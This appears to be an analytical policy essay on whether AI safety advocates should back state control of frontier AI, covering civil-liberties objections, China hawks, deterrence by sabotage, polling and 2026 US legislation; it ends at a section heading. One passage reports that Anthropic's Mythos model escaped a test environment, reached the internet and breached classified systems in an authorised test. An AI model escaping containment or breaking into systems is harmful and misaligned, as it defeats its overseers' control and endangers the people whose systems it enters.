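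The reply is weakest for classified programmes. A federal AGI project would probably be classified, since security is the usual reason for proposing one. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records. Few members of Congress would know the details, and those who did couldn't discuss them in public.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows how oversight of a government programme can fail. The agency relied on a statute, a special court approved the collection, and congressional committees were supposed to oversee it. The collection still ran for years before the public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In 2015, in a case brought by the ACLU, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the collection.

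Judges may not be much help in wartime either. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, it said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Inspectors general, who are meant to investigate abuses from inside the government, are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

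A careful statute could fix some of this. It could ban particular uses, give technically trained inspectors the right to see classified work, and let people sue without first proving that they had been watched under a secret programme. The Supreme Court required that proof when it dismissed a challenge to surveillance in 2013. But a president could still disobey the statute. Supporters of state control can more easily defend an open, civilian laboratory than a secret one, but an open laboratory would do less for those who want state control in order to keep dangerous models secret.

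### What an endorsement would cost

When an advocate calls for state control in December 2026, most listeners will think of Trump and Hegseth, who would choose the first people to run an AI agency if Congress or the White House acted soon. The advocate may instead have in mind a well-designed agency in the 2030s. Listeners will also remember the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An ACLU lawyer who spent the spring arguing that the Pentagon had abused its power over the company will hear a proposal to give the government more of that power as support for the Pentagon, whatever the advocate thinks of the president.

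The democratic case for state control makes this worse, because the administration's allies already use it. AFPI's Thayer argues that officials who answer to the public, rather than profit-seeking corporations, should set the terms of war. A safety advocate who says that elected governments, not chief executives, should control AI is making nearly the same argument, though defence officials want that control to use AI more freely. She would have to say early and plainly that she opposed the treatment of Anthropic. The best-known safety groups, the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation, missed one chance to do so when they didn't file briefs in the Washington appeal.

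Civil-liberties groups would probably oppose safety advocates on state control of AI but keep working with them on other issues, such as whistleblower protection or limits on government surveillance. They are used to such alliances. EFF supports net neutrality rules that Cato opposes, but the two filed together for Anthropic. The ACLU has long defended people whose views it dislikes.

The break would be wider if the groups were working together on who should govern AI. A coalition letter on federal AI policy is hard to write when one signatory wants a national AI laboratory and another expects to sue it. Civil-liberties groups might also refuse to let the safety group speak for the coalition because they fear reporters would attribute its position to all of them. The damage would be greatest if the safety group endorsed a project under the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, and probably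 very small if it endorsed a small government stake with no say over the models.

EFF has less joint work with safety advocates to withdraw from, because it doubts many of their claims about danger. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, EFF said that regulators should dispel hype rather than add to it, and that nothing about Mythos was dangerous enough to justify export controls. But it accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited, rational and evenhanded rules. Safety advocates could use that opening to pursue a narrow law on testing or security, though this would be harder after endorsing state control. EFF objected that the export controls deprived the public of tools needed for free expression, and a government that controlled the models could restrict access in the same way.

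A safety group could keep some goodwill among civil-liberties groups by campaigning for the data-broker bill before saying anything about state ownership of AI. The campaign would show that the group takes surveillance seriously, and it would help even if state control never came. It wouldn't persuade the ACLU to accept a classified federal AGI project.

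## What national security hawks would offer and what they would ask in return

Safety advocates who call for state control would lose some support among libertarians, open-source developers and civil-liberties groups, but might gain some among national security hawks. In AI policy, hawks are people who want the United States to stay ahead of China, stop foreign spies from stealing model weights, and give the military and intelligence agencies the best models. Some want a government project to build those models, while others would leave the work to private companies under contract. A few fear that an American crash programme would provoke China into sabotaging it.

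### Hawks who want a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of it would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought no private company could keep its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, because that would take constant monitoring of staff, secure facilities and guarded data centres. He also thought that a chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He argued that a government could instead "spend some of our lead" by delaying a training run when the safety tests looked bad.

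He expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily, without the government buying them, and to work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He admitted he wasn't confident the government would run this competently. No such merger had happened by December 2026, though officials became much more alarmed that year, roughly when he said they would.

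The idea reached Congress five months after the essay. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. All 12 members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders first. Neither measure involves owning a company, so the proposal was closer to a very large procurement programme than its name suggests, and it contained no safety conditions.

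Two commissioners discussed the plan the following February in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), but Congress never created the programme. In its next annual report, the commission asked for a large initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Trump used the Manhattan Project comparison only for the Genesis Mission.

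*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which followed a year of research, examined how to secure a national project. It judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier companies, and warned that setting up a secure alternative would not be easy. If it is right about the companies, a project that merged them would probably employ some of the same spies.

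### Hawks who prefer contracts

The main hawkish bills of 2026 would leave AI companies in private hands, and hawks have good reasons to want that. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier AI company to imagine the government forcing Anthropic to train the refusals out of a model. In this scenario, the company complies slowly, a few senior researchers leave, their teams have to reorganise, and investors start to worry about political risk. Eventually the government guarantees the company's debts and gains control of a developer that has fallen behind.

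This is a thought experiment, and a well-paid team might tolerate more coercion than jhallard thinks. But researchers in California can easily move to a competitor, and jhallard notes that Meta hired stars from OpenAI and DeepMind at enormous salaries without catching up. If the models are useful to the military only while they are the best, the Pentagon needs suppliers who want to work for it.

Thomas Wright, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media (2026) that pressure from the Pentagon could make technology companies more cautious about government work, because officials might ruin or partially nationalize a company that took a wrong step.

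Hawks who prefer contracts can still try to compel a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon threatened to do in its dispute with Anthropic. They could support a safety group on security and testing, but they have little reason to want a federal AGI project.

### Hawks who fear provoking China

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued against the commission's plan. They pictured the project as a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it. They argued that China's leaders would expect the project to end in American domination or in an AI that nobody could control, and so would have strong reason to attack it first.

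*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains both the United States and China. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence can hack its computers and ruin the training run or, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. To keep this situation stable, the paper proposes that governments say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. It also proposes that they track advanced chips and guard model weights against theft.

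*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that such threats could themselves start a military conflict. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a deterrent. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues because they also want better security at AI companies.

They also argue against a voluntary pause in their paper. They say that armies want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that neither side could check whether the other had stopped. Their arguments therefore count against both safety advocates who endorse a federal AGI project and those who ask China and the United States to stop on trust.

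Some security specialists also criticize the Manhattan Project comparison. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison is misdirecting AI policy. But she accepts one part of the nuclear analogy, that no single person, whether a president or a company's chief executive, should make decisions that could harm millions. She wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

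### What hawks said in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the argument in April. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reported that the model wrote a complete, working exploit overnight, and that it escaped a test environment and connected to the internet. In June Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems within hours. Security experts cited in The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Breached 'Almost All' Classified Systems in Hours* said the results came from an authorised test, not an attack on live networks.

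Hawks mostly saw Mythos as a reason to beat China in AI. David Feith (2026), a former State Department official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of frontier AI. He wanted a clearer strategy, stronger rules and tighter enforcement, mainly to keep American technology out of China. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks (The Cairo Review). The agency might support keeping a dangerous model from the public, but it is unlikely to want Anthropic to stop building better ones.

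Export controls had the most support. Lawfare reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act, despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser. The act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House committee on China in April that no such sales should be licensed. He said nobody in 1962 would have sold Moscow even America's second-best rockets. In June, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to add five measures to the annual defence bill, warning that smuggling, rented computing power and copying from American models were eroding the country's lead.

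A May statement from Senator Banks's office (2026) comes closest to setting terms for safety advocates. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, rejects a laissez-faire approach because it neglects "serious and novel threats", heavy rules because they would give up the lead, and arms-control agreements because he expects China to break them. He would allow limited talks with Chinese officials, and his test for them is whether a policy would be in America's interest even if America adopted it alone. Better security at AI companies and testing for dangerous abilities pass easily, but a pause that depends on China pausing too would fail.

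That became a practical issue in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026) reported that 17 Democratic senators had asked Trump to negotiate common rules for testing and to consider a mutual pause. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the summit but said it was very important to keep leading the AI race (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, though, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, he said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. A safety group that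 had promised hawks never to mention an agreement with China would then have been saying less in favor of one than the president was.

### The terms of a bargain

Safety advocates and hawks already agree on a few measures, for different reasons. Both want AI companies to protect their model weights, advocates because a thief could strip out the safeguards and hawks because China could use the model. Safety researchers can use testing to learn whether a model is too dangerous to release, and generals can use it to learn how the model could help or harm their forces. Incident reports help advocates learn how AI agents escape control and help hawks notice foreign intruders.

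Export controls are the clearest case of cooperation between AI safety advocates and China hawks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The group cited an estimate that smugglers got 140,000 of these chips into China in 2024. It worked with China hawks on this without saying anything about who should own AI companies.

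None of these measures needs state control, so endorsing state control would have to win over hawks whom a chip bill or a testing law could not. Most of them share Aschenbrenner's view, but they are few and don't run the administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke in September of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

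In return for backing a federal AGI project, hawks would probably ask for four things, none of which anybody has yet put in writing as an offer:

- speed, since they want the project in order to stay ahead of China
- secrecy, which would keep most outside safety researchers away from the models and the test results
- military use with few limits
- silence about slowing down, at least while China is close behind

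Safety advocates should ask for their conditions before Congress provides any money, because they will have much less influence afterwards. They could ask for a safety office that can stop a training run and for outside inspectors with security clearances. Aschenbrenner himself suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials. It would also help to ask hawks how many months of the lead they would spend on safety, and who would decide.

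### How a programme could lose its safety purpose

An advocate might tell officials that advanced AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and that the government should therefore control it. The officials could accept the comparison and conclude that the United States must get the technology first. The advocate would then have helped create a programme whose managers don't share her reason for wanting it.

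Something like this happened in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly so that someone could delay a dangerous training run, while the commission recommended a project and a race, with no provision for delay. It isn't clear how much the commissioners took from him, but some safety supporters felt responsible. In a discussion of *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one wrote "we contributed to this", reasoning that many important people had read his essay.

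Competition with China also makes officials willing to accept more danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Aschenbrenner's plan assumed America would be far enough ahead to delay for safety, and his example of a delay was three months. With China only about four months behind in August 2026, a delay that long would use up most of the lead, so the official in charge would be under great pressure to refuse it.

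A programme can also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying, but nearly everyone else kept working.

Even without a programme, the administration can turn safety advocates' argument for American primacy against them. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating primacy as a security imperative, the administration can call any slowdown strategically dangerous. Safety advocates who had spent a year saying the same about primacy would struggle to object. The Cairo Review adds that Beijing may start to see safety standards as a way to shut it out, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

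### Why hawks are still useful messengers

But hawks can say things about AI that politicians would ignore from a safety group. Dean Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* that for two years, anyone who said future models might be dangerous risked being suspected of secretly being a "doomer" who wanted regulation. A China hawk is harder to accuse of wanting to hold back American industry. When Banks's office writes that AI poses serious and novel threats, a Republican colleague can agree without siding with the safety movement. The 42 votes for the chip bill also suggest that security arguments can persuade Republicans to oppose a White House adviser.

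But hawks have often backed down when Trump was involved. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that hawks in Congress had mostly stopped short of challenging his deals to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China. Hawks also tend to warn more about theft and hacking than about an AI escaping human control. A politician who hears only their warnings may decide that a well-guarded American superintelligence would be safe.

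Safety advocates also need the introduction less than they did in 2024. On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small research non-profit, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI companies were racing to automate their own research. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He presented loss of control as a danger in its own right.

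### Which other allies a bargain would cost

Hawks most value the concessions that other allies would find hardest to forgive. Peace-minded supporters, who back AI safety partly because they oppose an arms race or autonomous weapons, would object to some steps that civil-liberties groups could accept. The likely reactions in the table are inferred from what each group has defended so far.

| Step that would please hawks | Civil-liberties groups | Peace-minded supporters |
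|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection of model weights | Little objection, unless it brings intrusive monitoring of staff | Little objection |
| Export controls on chips | Little objection, though EFF opposed controls on access to models | Some unease about a trade war with China |
| Classified testing | Objection, unless the public learns the main results | Some distrust |
| Military use with few limits | Strong opposition | Strong opposition |
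| A federal AGI project run by the Pentagon or an intelligence agency | Strong opposition | Strong opposition |
| Silence about slowing down or an agreement with China | Little interest | Strong opposition |

A safety group can offer hawks the first two steps without giving up much, and it can offer the third if Congress requires a public summary of the tests. A civilian project would offend civil-liberties groups less than a military one, but it would appeal less to hawks who want the models for the armed forces.

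Staying silent about slowing down would hurt safety advocates because they already have allies who want to talk about it. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, reported that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the AI arms race the week before the September summit. Maria Cantwell was among the 17 senators who wrote to Trump, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A group that dropped the subject to please hawks would abandon an ally from the fight over state AI laws.

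## How each party and its voters respond to state control

Party labels are a poor guide to who supports state control of AI. In the first week of June 2026, Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Donald Trump, a Republican president, both talked about giving the public shares in AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea, though OpenAI's chief executive had been promoting a version of it for a year.

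### Sanders, Trump and a public stake

Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to Americans. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* put the fund's intended size at roughly $7 trillion. The government would also get half the votes and half the board seats, which Sanders said would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens", according to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*. Officials could use that power to stop almost anything a company planned to do.

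Trump was vaguer, and did not endorse a 50% stake or public votes on company boards. On 5 June he told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", and offered his Intel deal as a model. He had told Intel that the government would help it in return for 10% of the company. He hoped that a share in the profits would make Americans like AI more. When a reporter asked whether it was odd to agree with Sanders, Trump said no. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the conversation shows that he recalled winning over many of Sanders's voters and said that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart".

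Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pushed the administration for a public stake over the previous year, and that the industry had in mind 1% to 5%. Altman and Trump both seem to have wanted to make AI more popular, while Sanders wanted power over the companies. Sanders soon distanced himself from the president. When an interviewer raised Trump's interest, Sanders said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing, according to *Sanders Makes Clear That He and Trump Have Different Ideas* (Reed, 2026).

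Sacks had responded to Sanders in a post a few hours before Trump spoke. He granted that the proposal had some appeal on the right, but warned of "Central Government AI". He also wrote that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He feared that the United States could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

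Sacks was right about the appeal. Steve Bannon's *War Room* had spent months attacking AI companies for destroying jobs and giving a few unelected technologists too much power, and someone who agrees may well want the government to take some of that power away. But other people on the populist right distrust Washington more. *The New American*, a magazine tied to the anti-communist John Birch Society, opposed the government stakes because they would concentrate even more power in Washington (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*).

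Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy and said that the venture capitalists who had fought Biden's mild AI rules were now silent. The claim of silence is unfair to Sacks, a venture capitalist who had objected a month earlier, but it reasonably describes many others.

The left also disagrees about public ownership. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defended government stakes in major companies, arguing that critics overlook the civic benefits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supported Sanders's goals but objected that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits and share prices. Libertarians at the Cato Institute had made nearly the same objection.

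### The equity talks since June

On 10 June, Trump said he would soon meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give the US government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

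In the autumn, Trump was still undecided about taking stakes in the leading AI companies. He told TIME on 28 September that he would not nationalize them, but when asked about taking shares he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by late October the government held stakes in about 40 companies in various industries, and that no agency published a full list. By early December nobody had announced a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

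A deal could still come quickly, because Trump wouldn't necessarily need Congress to accept shares that a company offered him. Safety advocates would have little influence over the terms. A group that had endorsed public stakes in general might have to say whether it supported a deal that gave Trump shares and did nothing for safety.

### A ban without ownership

In September Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which proposed much stronger control over AI without any state ownership. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Building or deploying either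 would be illegal, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. By most estimates GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, so this would stop every frontier AI company. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

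Shareholders would keep all their shares under this bill, but the government would have far more say over what their companies could build than a 10% stake would give it. Safety advocates who want the state to be able to stop superintelligence therefore don't need to support public ownership. But both bills carry Sanders's name, and free-market critics have already treated them as one plan.

### What voters have told pollsters

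The evidence on public ownership of AI companies is thin. The most useful poll is Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 June and 29 June. An older poll, reported by The Washington Times (2025), covered government stakes in companies generally. For that poll, PUP Research surveyed 600 people online on 22 August 2025, just as Trump was announcing the Intel deal. The evidence on regulation is better and includes the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, which reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026.

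| What people supported or believed | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should have a stake in national-security firms that get taxpayer support (PUP Research, 2025) | 62% | 49% at most | 83% |
| AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Verasight, 2026) | 69% | 82% | 59% |
| The government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk (Verasight, 2026) | 81% | 83% | 80% |
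| The US government, not AI companies, should have the final say in safety disputes (Verasight, 2026) | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, 2026) | 65% | 77% | 53% |

Republicans supported government stakes much more than Democrats did in 2025, while Democrats supported the AI fund much more than Republicans did in 2026. Each party's voters may like public ownership when their own side proposes it, but the questions were too different to prove that. PUP Research asked about companies that had already received public money, which makes a stake sound like a fair return, while Verasight asked about taking half of a company's stock by law.

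Verasight's wording also favored Sanders's proposal. The pollster asked about requiring companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", without mentioning government votes or board seats. Support would probably be lower if the question described federal officials taking control of OpenAI. None of these polls covered hard nationalization or a federal AGI project, so a group that cites the 69% as support for either is overstating the evidence.

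The answers about the power to block releases are more useful to safety advocates. The parties differed by only 3 points on it, compared with 23 points on the stock transfer. Support was almost as high as for public disclosure of safety tests and independent review of models, which each had 89%.

Voters also distrust AI companies. In Verasight's poll, only 15% wanted the companies to have the final say in a safety dispute, and only 9% thought they proposed rules out of a genuine wish to protect the public. In a June 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 52% considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech. Republicans were evenly split in the 2026 poll, and very conservative voters still saw big government as the greater threat.

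Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, while the two were in a public dispute. The government led by 30% to 14%, and most people chose neither. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. These results don't show that voters trust the government to run AI. A voter could want officials to be able to stop a dangerous release and still doubt that they could build a good model themselves, and none of these surveys asked whether people thought officials could build one.

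Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. A December 2025 poll by Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans more. The rest mostly trusted neither party or didn't know. Voters with such weak opinions may be open to persuasion, but may also adopt whatever position their party's leaders eventually take.

### How leaders make an issue partisan

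Most people don't have time to read an AI bill, but they can judge it by who supports it. A Republican who usually agrees with Trump, for example, has some reason to expect to agree with him again. Political scientists call such signals party cues. While the leaders of each party disagree among themselves, as they do on AI, the cues are mixed and public opinion stays mixed too. Once one party's leaders support a policy and the other's oppose it, voters tend to divide along party lines.

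*Party over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, reported four experiments that showed how strong the effect can be. Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare programme. A generous version paid a family with one child $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child, and provided food stamps, full medical insurance and help with housing and job training. A harsh version paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, offered little else, and ended after 18 months.

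When Cohen didn't tell students which party in Congress supported the programme, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. When he did tell them, they followed their party and almost ignored the contents. Liberals supported the harsh programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Being told the party's position also changed what students believed about the programme's effects and its moral meaning. The students mostly denied that their party had influenced them, though they expected it to influence other people.

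Cohen's students were responding to parties that seemed united, but real voters usually hear disagreement within each party. Later work also suggests that facts matter more than his results imply. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John G. Bullock found that when people read a detailed description of a policy, its contents usually affected their opinions at least as much as party cues did. A safety group can therefore partly counter a party cue against a bill by explaining the bill well, if people are willing to listen.

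Cues can also move Republicans to the left. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards the position they were told was his. If Trump bought a stake in OpenAI, Republican support for such stakes might rise quickly, then fall just as quickly if the next Democratic president used the shares to influence the company.

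Verasight ran a small test of this kind on AI policy. It told a randomly chosen group of respondents that the stock transfer was Sanders's idea and described the same proposal to the rest without his name. When respondents heard his name, support fell from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans, but the share of people who strongly supported the proposal rose by 3 points.

The fall among Republicans was probably real, but its size is uncertain. If Republicans made up about a third of the sample, only around 280 heard each version, so chance could have shifted the result by 9 or 10 points in either direction. The overall fall of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Verasight also tested only Sanders's name, so the result can't show how Democrats would respond to a Trump plan, or how anyone would respond to a proposal from a safety group they had never heard of.

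Sanders's name made his plan more partisan, but 48% of Republicans still supported it after hearing it was his, which may be the more interesting result for a safety group. However, these people heard only one sentence about the plan. In a real campaign, they would also hear months of advertising that called it socialism.

Opinion of AI companies has started to divide by party. In the annual Axios Harris Poll on corporate reputation, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. Trump's friendliness towards the industry may be one reason, though Democrats also worry more about losing their jobs to AI.

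Some people in the safety movement expect AI to become a partisan issue by 2028 whatever they do, because voters will care about it more. They may be right, since advocacy groups are small compared with the parties. But a group still has some influence over how partisan its own proposals look. Launching a public ownership plan with Sanders would give Republicans an easy reason to reject it, and launching one with Trump would do the same for Democrats.

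### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So Democrats can't claim that voters elected them to regulate AI, let alone nationalize it.

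The industry had spent heavily to prevent regulation. Its main group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

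The first candidate Leading the Future opposed was Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. But the group's affiliate attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration officers use. The affiliate evidently thought Manhattan Democrats would care more about immigration enforcement than about a safety law that most of them would probably like.

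A candidate who had endorsed government ownership of OpenAI would have been easier to attack on AI itself, at least in a competitive district. We can't tell from the midterms how much that would have hurt the candidate, because the main spending fights were over regulation. It is also unclear how much the pro-safety money achieved, since many of the Democrats it helped would have won anyway in such a good year for their party.

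### Three bills, none with public ownership

The three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress by early December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would have the government take shares in a company. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* sets out how they differ.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
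|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A bipartisan draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and officials could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

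All three bills include the power to block a release, which 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported in Verasight's poll. A safety group that supports one of them can therefore cite much stronger polling than a group that supports public ownership. It also has sponsors who will share the work, while a group proposing a federal AGI project would first have to find some.

Even so, Democrats can't pass these bills alone. They will need enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. According to Stan, Trump told TIME that regulation could put AI companies out of business. Overriding a veto would take many more Republicans.

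Sanders's stock tax might avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, because Congress can pass taxes in a reconciliation bill. Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget from those bills, so Congress would probably have to drop the board seats and voting rights. The government would then hold a large investment but have much less control over AI. Trump could also veto the bill, and he has never said he wants the government to own half of these companies.

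Trump is more open to a small government stake than to a regulator that can block a model, but most Democrats in Congress would not trust him with the shares or the influence that comes with them. A safety group that endorsed a Trump stake would lose support among the Democrats it needs for regulation, and might gain nothing on safety. Endorsing Sanders's version instead would make it harder for Republicans like Maloy to work with the group.

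### Who would use the power next

Any new power over AI that a president receives will eventually pass to a successor. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if he signed it in the summer of 2027, the regulator would gain its main powers at about the time he left office. Both parties would be creating the regulator without knowing whether the other party would run it.

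The Intel stake shows that a later administration can use what Congress gave an earlier one for a very different purpose. Biden signed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to subsidise semiconductor factories. In 2025 Trump's officials turned grants that Intel was due to receive, mostly under that law, into a 10% holding worth $8.9 billion at the time. Democrats who had voted for the subsidies had not voted to make the government a shareholder. Similarly, Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand safety reports, and the Pentagon later threatened to use it to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

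Government ownership is harder to undo than an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI as soon as he returned to office, but a future president who disliked a public stake in OpenAI would have to find buyers for tens of billions of dollars of shares, and might sell them cheaply to political allies. A president who liked the stake could use its voting rights for purposes its supporters did not intend. A federal AGI project would be even harder to undo, because the next president would inherit the models.

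Congress can reduce the risk by making a power expire unless Congress renews it, or by limiting the purposes for which officials may use it. It could also give the shares to an independent board whose members serve fixed terms, but that protection is weaker than it used to be. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of independent labour boards out of their jobs while they challenged their dismissals in court.

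Sanders's doubts about Trump apply to his own June bill. If it passed before 2029, Trump's appointees could be the first to vote the public's shares. If supporters would let a president's appointees vote those shares only under a Democrat, Republicans are likely to notice and to accept the arrangement only under a Republican.

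## How advocates come to look statist or captured

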